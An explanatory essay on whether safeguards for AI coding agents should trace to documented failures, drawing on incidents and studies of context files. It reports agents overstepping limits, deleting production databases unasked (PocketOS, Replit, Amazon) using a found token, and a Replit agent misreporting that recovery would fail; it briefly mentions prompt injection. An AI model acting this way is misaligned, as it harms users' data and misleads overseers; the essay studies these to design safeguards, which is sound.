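# Should every AI safeguard trace to a documented failure? Evidence and complexity in the governance of AI agents

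## What does it mean to tie a safeguard to a documented failure?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: its instructions, tools, permissions and memory, and the checks on its work. A safeguard is any rule, check, permission limit, approval step or design choice meant to prevent or limit harm from an agent. Many safeguards sit in the harness because a company that uses an agent can change the agent's permissions in an afternoon but usually cannot retrain the model.

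Some people who build agents think a safeguard should exist only if it addresses a failure that has already happened. Others think the worst failures need safeguards in advance, because they must not happen even once. Another concern is that safeguards accumulate and interfere with each other. Legislators face a similar question when they decide whether to require safeguards before anyone has documented the harm.

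In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, whose customers depend on that live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the trouble began with an error in staging, the practice copy of a system. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written on behalf of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion command to the live storage volume. Nobody had told it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's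 incident monitor.

Railway already had a safeguard against this. Its dashboard delayed volume deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. A separate post by Abdelwahab includes a simplified version of the code, in which a request to delete a volume schedules the deletion for a later date. But the agent called an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the delay to that interface.

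Limiting the token to one project instead of the whole account might also have helped. A context file, which holds standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of its work, could have included an instruction never to delete storage, but that would have been less reliable. PIAIC's course text *Harness Engineering* distinguishes written requests, which a model can ignore, misread or lose in a long session, from limits that the harness enforces whatever the model does.

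### The tracing requirement

The tracing requirement is the rule that each safeguard must point to a documented failure that justifies it. It consists of a test for adding a safeguard, a record that links the safeguard to its failure, and a test for removing it. Under the adding test, anyone who proposes a safeguard has to name the event it answers and explain how it would have prevented that event or limited the damage. The record keeps that answer for whoever inherits the system. For the PocketOS deletion it might look like this:

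| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | A coding agent deleted a customer's production volume through Railway's programming interface |
| Date | 24 April 2026 |
| Cause | The agent found a long-lived token with account-wide rights; the interface ran deletions at once, with no way to undo them |
| Safeguard | All deletions through the interface wait 48 hours and a customer can undo them; deletion of backups waits too |
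| Owner | The team that maintains the interface |
| Removal condition | No single credential can delete production storage without a second person's approval, and a trial with an agent confirms it |

The date comes from the listing on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The failure, cause and safeguard come from Abdelwahab, who doesn't name an owner or a removal condition, so those two entries are illustrations.

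The cause is harder to identify than the table suggests. TechSpot reports that PocketOS founder Jer Crane put more weight on Railway's design than on the model's behaviour. He objected that one call could wipe a volume without confirmation, and that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab concedes that the delay was missing, and also cites the over-broad token, which Railway's set-up flow made easy to create by accident, and an agent that drifted from its task. Each cause calls for a different safeguard, so a documented failure justifies adding a safeguard but doesn't determine which one.

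Records can also become outdated. The OECD's entry lists significant data loss, while Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. A team that wrote its record in the first days after the incident and never updated it would have the severity wrong.

Developers can easily test whether a line in a context file can be removed by deleting it, giving the agent some ordinary work and seeing whether the old mistake returns. A deletion delay is harder to test. A year without a lost database could mean that the delay is working or that agents have stopped making the mistake, and removing the delay from the live system to find out would put somebody's database at risk.

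### Where the rule comes from

Mitchell Hashimoto, the programmer who created the infrastructure tool Terraform, gave the practice its best-known wording. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) writes that whenever an agent makes a mistake, he takes the time to engineer a solution so that the agent never makes that mistake again. For simple problems, such as an agent that keeps running the wrong command, he adds a line to AGENTS.md, a common name for a context file. For others, he writes a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs a selection of the tests, so that the agent can detect its own mistakes. He says of the context file for Ghostty, his terminal program, that "[e]ach line in that file is based on a bad agent behavior" and that the lines almost completely resolved the problems.

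That is one programmer's report on one project, with no count of mistakes before and after. Hashimoto's rule also differs from the tracing requirement, because it calls for a fix after every mistake but allows fixes that no mistake prompted. Ghostty's file happens to contain only fixes prompted by mistakes, but he doesn't demand that of anyone else's.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, does demand a failure behind each rule. Two months later, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) wrote that "You only add constraints when you've seen a real failure" and that each line of a good context file should be "traceable back to a specific thing that went wrong". His reason is that the file goes into the model's instructions at every turn, and the more rules compete for the model's attention, the less each one matters.

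Later in the same post, Osmani states the rule more loosely, saying a line should trace to "a specific past failure or a hard external constraint". He does not define the second clause, which is broad. The clear cases would be a statute that forbids a company to send patient records abroad, a contract under which a person must approve every payment, or a hosting service that rejects files above a certain size. All of these apply before any agent has failed. The legislature may well have passed the statute as a precaution against a harm nobody had yet seen, yet the team must still include it in the file, even though the wording bars the team from adding precautions of its own.

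It is less clear whether a policy that a company's security department writes on a hunch is external to the engineers who have to follow it. Osmani's own examples of what belongs in a context file include the choice of package manager, the formatting style and the instruction "always use our logger". These are house conventions that no outsider imposes and that need not stem from a failure. A narrower reading would admit only constraints that the team cannot change and that carry a definite penalty, but it would exclude much of Osmani's list until the agent had made a relevant mistake, such as picking the wrong package manager.

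Both men call this work harness engineering. *There Are No New Engineering Disciplines* describes the term's attribution as contested, which seems right. Hashimoto knew of no accepted name and offered this one as the term he used himself. Osmani credits Viv Trivedy, and so does Kyle (2026) in *Skill Issue*, a post from the company HumanLayer that also quotes Hashimoto's definition. Six days after Hashimoto's post, OpenAI published Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026). Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, noticed that the word "harness" occurs only once in the text of Lopopolo's post and wondered whether Hashimoto had inspired the title.

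According to Osmani, Trivedy starts from a behaviour that the builder wants, or wants to fix, and works out which component would deliver it. This method requires only that a component have a purpose, which is a much weaker requirement than tracing it to a past failure. Osmani endorses both requirements in the same post without noting the difference.

### What counts as a failure

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial and reputational losses to organisations count as harm to property,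 so the PocketOS deletion qualifies as an incident. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses are classed as hazards.

That second category is too wide for justifying a safeguard because it combines evidence that an agent will take a dangerous step with evidence only that it could. The stronger evidence comes from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent sends a deletion command and a permission rule rejects it. The weaker evidence comes from hazards in the narrower sense, which are conditions that could plausibly lead to an incident, whether or not they ever have, such as a token with account-wide rights in a file that an agent can read.

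Other catalogues define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms", as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe it in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, so an event that the OECD would file as a hazard can appear there as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. An organisation that adopts the slogan "no safeguard without an incident" therefore still has to decide which events count as incidents. It also has to work out which safeguard an incident calls for, since the OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an event but, as Perset and colleagues state, offers no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action.

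The strict version of the tracing requirement counts only real incidents. Looser versions also accept near misses and test results, such as a trial in which engineers leave an over-broad token in a sealed-off copy of the system and watch whether the agent uses it. Hashimoto and Osmani both practise a much looser version than the strict one, even though Osmani uses the phrase "real failure". His main example is an agent that submitted code with a test commented out, which he then merged by accident. That is a nuisance, and on its own it would hardly meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

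At Railway, the strict version would not have justified extending the delay to the interface until an agent had deleted a customer's volume through it. A rule that accepts near misses would have justified the extension as soon as a permission limit stopped an agent's deletion request. A rule that accepts tests would have let Railway look for the gap with a dummy database.

It also matters whose failures count and how far a safeguard may extend beyond the failure that prompted it. Osmani writes that a team's own failure history shapes the right harness, and that nobody can download one. Yet a team that narrows its tokens after reading about PocketOS is also responding to a documented failure, even though it happened to someone else. After an agent deleted one volume, Railway put a delay on all deletions. Few would object to that, but the further a safeguard extends beyond the original event,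 the more it relies on judgement about what could go wrong next, the kind of reasoning the tracing requirement is meant to restrain.

### Three positions

Some people think a safeguard is justified only if it traces to a documented failure. Their best argument is that people can always imagine another way for an agent to go wrong. Each resulting rule looks harmless by itself, and later nobody dares delete it because nobody knows why it is there.

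People who want to act before harm occurs deny that a safeguard needs a documented failure. They favour ex ante safeguards, which a team adopts before seeing a failure, over ex post ones, which respond to a failure. Engineers at Anthropic give an example in a post on the infrastructure for its agents. In an earlier design, the code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker who hid instructions in text that Claude would read (a prompt injection) only had to persuade Claude to look through its own environment. The engineers put the credentials out of reach because such an attack was possible, and they don't mention an actual one. They thought that narrowing the credentials' permissions would be too weak a fix, because it relies on a guess about what an increasingly capable model cannot do with them.

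Precautions can also address problems less serious than disasters. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI used agents to write all the code for a product of about a million lines, and imposed a strict layered architecture early on. Companies usually wait until they have hundreds of engineers to do this. Lopopolo's reason was that agents work best within strict boundaries and a predictable structure, and that these constraints let a team move fast without the architecture drifting.

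Much of this disagreement depends on how much damage the first failure does. Let *p* be the chance that a failure occurs in a given year without the safeguard, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the yearly cost of keeping the safeguard, including the attention it takes up. If the safeguard works, it is worth having when *pL* is greater than *c*. Requiring a documented failure means refusing to act on any estimate of *p* until the failure has happened once. When Hashimoto's agent runs a wrong command, *L* is a few minutes, so waiting does little harm. But if *L* is $1 million and *c* is $5,000, the safeguard is worth having at any *p* above 0.5% a year, and at that rate a company would wait 200 years on average for the failure that would let it act. Supporters of tracing reply that nobody can tell 0.5% from 0.005% by thinking about it, and that a team that trusts such guesses will end up paying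 *c* many times over.

The third position starts from that last drawback. Governance complexity is the number of safeguards in force and the ways they interact with one another and with the people who run them. Those who want to limit it argue that a documented failure does not by itself justify a safeguard. An engineering post on harness design from Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works, because every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and such assumptions become outdated as models improve. Kyle advises as few instructions as reasonably possible. Lopopolo's team replaced one big context file, which had become "a graveyard of stale rules", with a map of roughly 100 lines that points to other documents.

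This worry can be an argument for tracing. If safeguards are burdensome in large numbers, a rule that excludes every speculative one keeps the number down, and Osmani defends tracing for this reason. But the worry can also be an argument against tracing, because an organisation's list of past failures only gets longer, and one failure can produce several safeguards that all trace back to it. Osmani's commented-out test led to a new line in the context file, a new automatic check before each commit and a new duty for the agent that reviews code. The PocketOS deletion led Railway to delay deletions through the interface, delay the deletion of backups and reconsider how it presents its tokens.

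A rule can also go stale even when a good record preserves the reason for adopting it, because that reason may no longer apply to newer models. Osmani calls his method a ratchet, and the only reason he gives for removing a rule is that a capable enough model has made it redundant. That may be enough for a reminder about package managers, but it doesn't cover a rule that now duplicates another safeguard, or one adopted after a fluke that no model was likely to repeat.

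## How does an agent's failure become a lasting safeguard?

Osmani lets a team add a constraint once it has seen a real failure. Someone then has to decide whether the failure deserves a safeguard and what form it should take. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) follows these decisions on a single project at Purdue University.

One of the authors, a professor of software engineering, spent 12 weeks in the spring of 2026 building a system that makes lecture slides and readings accessible to people with disabilities. The US Department of Justice had given large public bodies until April 2026 to do this, and instructors at his university were repairing documents by hand. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code. The professor set the goals, chose the architecture and decided what to deploy, but he read almost none of the code, to find out whether quality could hold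 up without a person inspecting it. The project cost about $60,000, most of it his salary. He kept 88 field notes, which the authors compared with the project's 18,662 commits (saved changes), roughly 220 a day.

### Governance conversion

Davis and colleagues call the process by which the engineer turned failures into safeguards governance conversion. It is a loop with five steps. First, agents' changes expose a weakness in the project, such as an ambiguous requirement or an unenforced boundary between components. Second, a person judges whether the failure is local or structural. A local failure is a defect in one place, and repairing it is enough. A structural failure means that the project lacks a rule, a check or a clear concept, so agents will probably make the same kind of mistake elsewhere. Third, the person turns the structural failure into a safeguard. Fourth, agents that later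 work on the project have fewer ways to go wrong. Fifth, as conversions add up, the project can take in more agent work with less supervision. More work then exposes new kinds of failure, so the loop never finishes.

The second step requires judging whether a failure is structural or local, which makes this process more selective than Hashimoto's practice of engineering a fix after every mistake. This judgement is also the least settled part of the theory. Davis and colleagues give no test for it, and they list tools that would help among the questions for future research. Claude began to suggest plausible safeguards only once the codebase contained enough examples.

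Safeguards in the study take two forms, controls and architecture. A control detects a failure or contains the damage after an agent has made a mistake. Tests and lints (programs that scan code for forbidden patterns) are controls. Architecture makes the mistake impossible. For example, an agent cannot invent a new repair action if the system accepts only a fixed list of them. By these definitions, Railway's deletion delay is a control, because an agent can still order the deletion. A token without permission to delete production storage would be architecture.

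The engineer used both forms, but controls more often than architecture. Of the 88 notes, 72 concern engineering. Of those, 35 fall under controls and 20 under architecture, and the rest deal with costs, how to frame the problem and what the model could do. The engineer wrote a note whenever something struck him as important, including decisions and changes of mind, so these are not counts of failures. A second author reclassified ten of the notes without seeing his labels. The two agreed on the broad class of all ten, and on the narrower category in six cases out of seven.

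Written instructions were not enough on their own. The engineer had templates for briefing agents and planning work, but with this many commits, even a rare lapse was certain to happen. If agents ignored an instruction in one commit out of 200 (an invented rate), the project's history would contain about 93 violations. He therefore backed his written rules with automatic checks that reject any change that breaks them.

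### Two conversions

In the first example, the engineer wanted to keep certain parts of the program out of others, and he initially assigned agents to audit the code for violations of these boundaries. When the codebase outgrew an agent's context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, he divided the audits into zones. The audits were expensive, their results varied from run to run, and the program's structure kept drifting anyway.

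He decided that better auditors would not solve this. Nobody had written down the existing architecture in a form that a program could use. He built a component catalogue with an entry for each zone, listing its files, boundary type and the checks that apply. At first the catalogue only told the auditing agents where to look. Then, zone by zone, he replaced the agents with ordinary analysis programs, which give the same answer every time.

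Davis and colleagues count this as architecture, though much of its value comes from the checks it made possible, which are controls. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are both and say they classified each by its main function. The split between 35 and 20 is therefore less clear-cut than it appears.

In the second example, agents starting a task had no way to tell which lints, conventions, tests and boundaries applied to the code they were about to change. They would make a plausible edit, fail a check and then repair the edit. They eventually succeeded, but they wasted time and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The project had light checks when an agent saved a change, stronger ones when the change joined the main code and the strongest before deployment. An agent that reached a late check had often lost track of why it had written the code.

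All the rules were already in the repository, scattered across several kinds of file. The engineer built a step that finds the constraints governing the files a change will touch and puts only those into the agent's brief before it edits anything. This partly addresses Osmani's worry that rules compete for a model's attention, because a project can have thousands of rules if each agent reads only the few that apply. Somebody still has to maintain all of them, though, and the selection step can also fail.

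### How large the apparatus grew

By the end of the study, the supporting material came to 1.16 million lines, or 2.75 times the production code.

| Material | Lines |
|---|---|
| Production code | 420,000 |
| Tests and other checks that run the program | 405,000 |
| Documentation for agents | 247,000 |
| Checks that scan the code without running it | 238,000 |
| Tooling | 162,000 |
| Infrastructure for agents | 110,000 |

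The scanning checks include 577 analyses specific to this project. The catalogue lists 41 representative mechanisms in ten families, which range from rationing the machine's capacity among agents to recording what changed in each document and why. The deepest stack has 14 mechanisms and grew in response to frequent failures in how a coordinating agent worked with its sub-agents. When a failure recurred despite one mechanism, the engineer added another alongside it.

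Some of this bulk is ordinary. Careful teams write many tests whether or not agents are involved, and without the checks that run the program, the ratio falls to about 1.8. Davis and colleagues also concede that code is only a proxy for complexity. But the engineer added the 14 mechanisms in response to failures he had seen, so the tracing requirement would have allowed all of them and would not have kept the stack small.

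A record of failures also seems to fall behind quickly. Even if all 55 notes on controls and architecture described separate failures, there would be about ten project-specific analyses for every note. Some failures probably led to dozens of analyses. Other analyses may be precautions, or may address failures the engineer never wrote about. Davis and colleagues could search the commit history to connect mechanisms with events, but a newcomer with only the field notes could not tell why most of the checks exist.

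Some measures limited growth. One check enforces a cap on the size of CLAUDE.md, the project's main context file, and the component catalogue let the engineer retire his auditing agents. Still, the paper lists growth in safeguards among the signs of governance conversion and does not say at what size growth would become a warning. Engineers at Anthropic, by contrast, have removed parts of a harness as models improved.

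### Did it pay off?

Davis and colleagues argue mainly that a person who reviews code must catch the same mistake each time it appears, whereas a person who turns it into a safeguard does the work once. On this view, strong checks can speed agents up. In one episode, the engineer converted an entire web front end of about 100,000 lines to TypeScript, a language with stricter checking, in two days, a job most teams would put off. The finished system processes one of his slide decks in about a minute for about a dollar, and the result either passes accessibility checks or does substantially better on them than the original.

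The evidence for a causal link is thin. The paper reports no defects after the TypeScript conversion "under the project's checks", but the value of those checks is in question. The pace of work rose in the early stages and fell later, when the engineer turned to hardening the product. The slowdown may not count against the safeguards, since the Justice Department had extended the deadline by a year and he no longer had to rush. The paper itself describes the compounding benefit as a tendency. No second team built the same system with fewer safeguards, and the paper reports no trial in which the engineer removed some of the 14 stacked mechanisms to see which ones mattered.

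Silent failures are also a problem, because the engineer let work through unless it showed signs of failure. Some users reported documents that had passed the accessibility checkers but lost part of their meaning. The existing checkers ignored many of the standard's requirements about meaning, so he built his own based on the standard. Governance conversion worked in this case because a human reader complained. A document that nobody read closely could have been wrong for months without prompting any safeguard.

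The study has evidence for both sides of the argument over whether every safeguard should trace to a documented failure. The engineer began with ex ante safeguards such as tests for conformance with the accessibility standard, requirements to preserve content and record the reason for each change, and off-the-shelf lints. Davis and colleagues found these "necessary but not sufficient", because agents still made plausible mistakes that nobody had specified in advance. He later applied the lessons to two new projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines, and made faster initial progress, although by then he also had 12 weeks of practice. New kinds of failure appeared there too. Safeguards that were ex post on the first project became ex ante on the next, so a team that only accepted safeguards traced to its own failures would have to repeat the first project's mistakes before it could use the lessons.

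All of this evidence comes from one engineer using one company's tools. He was also an author, led the classification of his own notes and had a stake in the method. The notes date from the time of the events and the commit history is an independent record, which limits how far memory could have improved the story. He also had 16 years of professional experience, and a less experienced person might misjudge which failures are structural. The paper presents the theory as a candidate for others to test and makes no claim about how often the process occurs elsewhere.

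They expect it to be harder to turn a failure into a lasting safeguard in large organisations. The engineer could change anything in his project as soon as he saw a pattern. In a company, the person who sees a failure recur may have no authority over the system that allows it, and can then make only a partial fix.

### Replit separates its databases

Replit runs a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin had been working on a web app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's database of executive contacts during a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin said that the app was a demo but the data was real, and that he lost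 about 100 hours of work.

The agent could do this because Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, as heise online explains, so an agent still developing the app could reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduces that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Over the weekend the company started automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes Masad. He also announced better rollback and said that Replit was working on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code.

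Separating the development agent from the live database is an architectural safeguard, because the agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach, however badly it misreads its instructions. The planning mode would similarly turn the code freeze from a written request into an enforced limit. Rollback is a control, since it repairs the damage afterwards.

Masad announced the separation and promised a postmortem in the same post, so the fix came before the full diagnosis. That did little harm here, because separating the databases blocks the deletion whatever led the agent to attempt it. Architecture has a practical advantage over controls in that a team often needs to know less about the cause of a failure. However, the separation does not stop an agent from giving a user false information about backups.

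Replit did not contest that its agent had deleted a production database. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, quotes an exclusive report on Masad's account that plays down the severity. According to the report, the incident "was not a catastrophic software failure", and Replit was able to recover the data. Software teams were already using the remedy, keeping test data apart from live data, long before coding agents existed, and Replit could have done so without waiting for a failure of its own.

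### Amazon disputes the cause

Amazon and the press disagree about what failed, and so about which safeguard would help. The first incident was in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make certain changes, and the tool opted to "delete and recreate the environment". A cost calculator for customers was down for 13 hours.

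Amazon blamed "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the newspaper's claim of a second event at AWS entirely false. The two accounts of the December event are compatible, since an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it. Amazon said that it had added numerous safeguards but named only mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. Peer review is a control, whereas the obvious remedy for the fault that Amazon identified, over-broad permissions, is an architectural change that narrows them. Amazon may have included that change among its unnamed safeguards. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable",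 in which case the company could have acted earlier.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week in March 2026. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two of them. On 2 March, an error partly caused by Amazon's AI tool Q showed customers incorrect delivery times at checkout, and the company lost 120,000 orders. On 5 March it lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many, after somebody deployed a change without using the formal documentation and approval process. The reported cause of the larger loss was a failure to use a safeguard that Amazon already had, and it did not involve AI.

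The internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and use an automated system that applies the company's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction" and said the measures were temporary and more durable safeguards would follow. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

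Amazon rejects much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that an engineer in that case followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of the incidents. It denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and says it has updated its internal guidance. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports that the company also specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off. The two-reviewer rule could still exist despite these denials, because in NDTV's account it covers changes to critical systems whether or not anyone used AI. The senior sign-off rule contradicts them, so either Amazon dropped the plan or the report was wrong.

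According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. As with the PocketOS deletion, the choice of safeguard depends on the cause. Extra sign-off makes sense if AI-assisted changes caused the outages, and updating the wiki makes sense if an old page did. Amazon also said in its statement that its systems let one team's error have a wider impact than it should have, which suggests limiting how far any single mistake can spread. Several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, more review could make matters worse by giving a smaller staff more work.

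Unlike most safeguards, the reset had an end date. A date is easier to enforce than a removal condition, but it does not depend on the evidence, so the extra reviews could lapse after 90 days even if the durable safeguards were not ready.

By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were wary of writing detailed rules for AI. In a memo to the company's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) writes that any definition of good practice with AI would probably look outdated within a year. Terkowitz also warns that measures such as token use or lines of code could increase costs and complexity if managers made them targets. Davis and colleagues likewise reject lines and commits as measures of progress, and suggest asking whether an organisation turns its agents' failures into safeguards that benefit later work. Counting the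 safeguards would not answer that question, because the count rises even when a new safeguard prevents nothing.

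## Do more rules and procedures make agents work better?

Osmani argues for short context files partly on the grounds that more rules divide a model's attention and weaken the effect of each one. Several researchers tested this in 2026 by giving agents, mostly coding agents, the same tasks with and without extra instructions. They measured how many tasks the agents solved and how much the work cost.

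### Context files

Gloaguen, Raychev and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each agent attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark built from issues in 11 popular Python projects. Those projects have no context files, so the researchers had each agent write one using the command its maker recommends. They also built a second benchmark, CtxBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed their own context files. Each agent attempted each task once under each condition, and solved it if its code passed all the tests.

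These are the success rates on CtxBench, in per cent:

| Model | No context file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Each model's figure has a standard error of about four points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Model-written files lowered average success by about two points here and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite. If the files had no effect, gaps at least that large would occur 37% and 87% of the time, respectively. The gain from developers' files could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). Only the difference between the two kinds of file reached the usual 5% threshold, with developers' files about four points ahead (p = 0.038), and this is weak evidence because it is one of four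 comparisons.

The effect on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench. Developers' files raised it too, for example from $1.15 to $1.30 a task with Sonnet 4.5. Costs rose because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and read more of the code, and they used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Cutting the testing section from GPT-5.2's files lowered the cost per CtxBench task from 47 cents to 37 cents, with no significant change in success.

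So a line in a context file can change what an agent does without changing how many tasks it solves. Hashimoto's report that his file almost completely resolved his agent's bad habits is consistent with these results, because an agent can run the wrong command and still pass every test. Much of the content in the model-written files also repeated the projects' other documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation, the files raised success by an average of 2.7%.

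Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between a file's length and either success or cost, although developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. Removing single sections from GPT-5.2's files also did not significantly change success. Both results count somewhat against Osmani's claim, but the long and short developers' files came from different projects, and nobody tried shortening them.

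Later papers disagree about what this study found. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) says that context files generally reduced success, while *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) says that they had no significant effect. Revisions to the study probably explain part of the disagreement. In an earlier version, Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that model-written files had a small negative effect and developer-written files had a small positive one. In the current version, they find that neither effect is distinguishable from chance.

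Polandra and colleagues' wording has some basis, since model-written files lowered the success rate in five of the eight model-benchmark pairings. But developers' files raised the rate for three of the four models. Neither version shows that a file developers wrote for their own project makes an agent fail more often.

### Two smaller experiments

Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs. The agent had no context file, had the whole file in its instructions, or could look things up in a set of topic pages. In that order, Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its attempts, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%.

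A study of this size could miss a large effect. By Khatri's simulation, it would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri calculates that the true differences are below 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex, but describes this as a summary of the data and not a firm bound.

In one near miss that Khatri examined, the task required the agent to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that such failures came from a lack of engineering skill, which the projects' existing files could not supply. When both agents repeated two of these tasks, adding the context file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

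The context file for opshin, one of the projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and attempts with the file took about a quarter less time. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact, but it suggests that a specific warning can save more time than it adds.

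The evidence on cost is also complicated. Khatri cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files made agents cheaper or faster, as do Polandra and colleagues. Khatri suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed because they used different agents. He describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as one of Claude agents, but three of the four agents in that study ran models from OpenAI or Qwen.

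Polandra and colleagues tested which of five kinds of content matter in a context file: an overview of the project, descriptions of its functions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the project. For each of five small Python libraries, they had Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a file for each of the 31 possible combinations of this content. The same model then tried once to rebuild the library from each file alone, for a total of 310 attempts.

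No Gemma library passed all the original tests, but about 13% of the GPT-5.4 libraries did. For GPT-5.4, files with rebuilding steps had the highest pass rate, 16.25%, compared with 12.5% for files with testing content. Each figure covers 80 libraries, so the difference is three libraries. The highest pass rates came from files with one to three kinds of content, but only six of the 31 combinations had more than three.

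Implementation details may even have hurt. About half of all the files included them, but those files produced only five of the 20 GPT-5.4 libraries that passed. That could also be luck, because the researchers compared five kinds of content with a single run of each. They acknowledge that rebuilding a library from a description is an unusual job, and they did not test what happens without a file.

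### How compliance falls as instructions multiply

Other researchers have tested the attention claim more directly by giving models increasing numbers of simple instructions and counting how many they follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this work. In a 2025 benchmark called IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models up to 500 instructions, each to include a specific word in a business report. At 500 instructions, the best model followed only 68%. The errors at high counts were mostly omissions, and at 150 to 200 instructions the models missed later instructions more often than earlier ones.

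In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as a forbidden word or a set number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that obeyed all of them. The format of the rules (list, table or prose) made no difference, nor did their placement in the system prompt or the user's message.

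This result may be less bad than it sounds, because a model can score zero on the strict measure and still comply well with each rule. If a model obeys each rule 95% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will obey all of 10 rules in about 60% of its responses, but all of 80 rules in fewer than 2%. A team that wants an agent never to delete storage needs to know how often the agent breaks that one rule when it has 79 others to follow.

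Kutomanov's own experiment comes closer to answering that question. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. Newer models can probably handle more, but Kutomanov has not published a comparable figure for them.

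Instructions and tasks can also interfere with each other. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that, across more than 8,000 prompts to three models, compliance with formatting rules fell by 2% to 21% when the model had to do another task at the same time. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response. A reminder restored compliance to 90–100%, but became unreliable when the researchers combined several rules. Kutomanov notes that in the same experiments, a formatting rule cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

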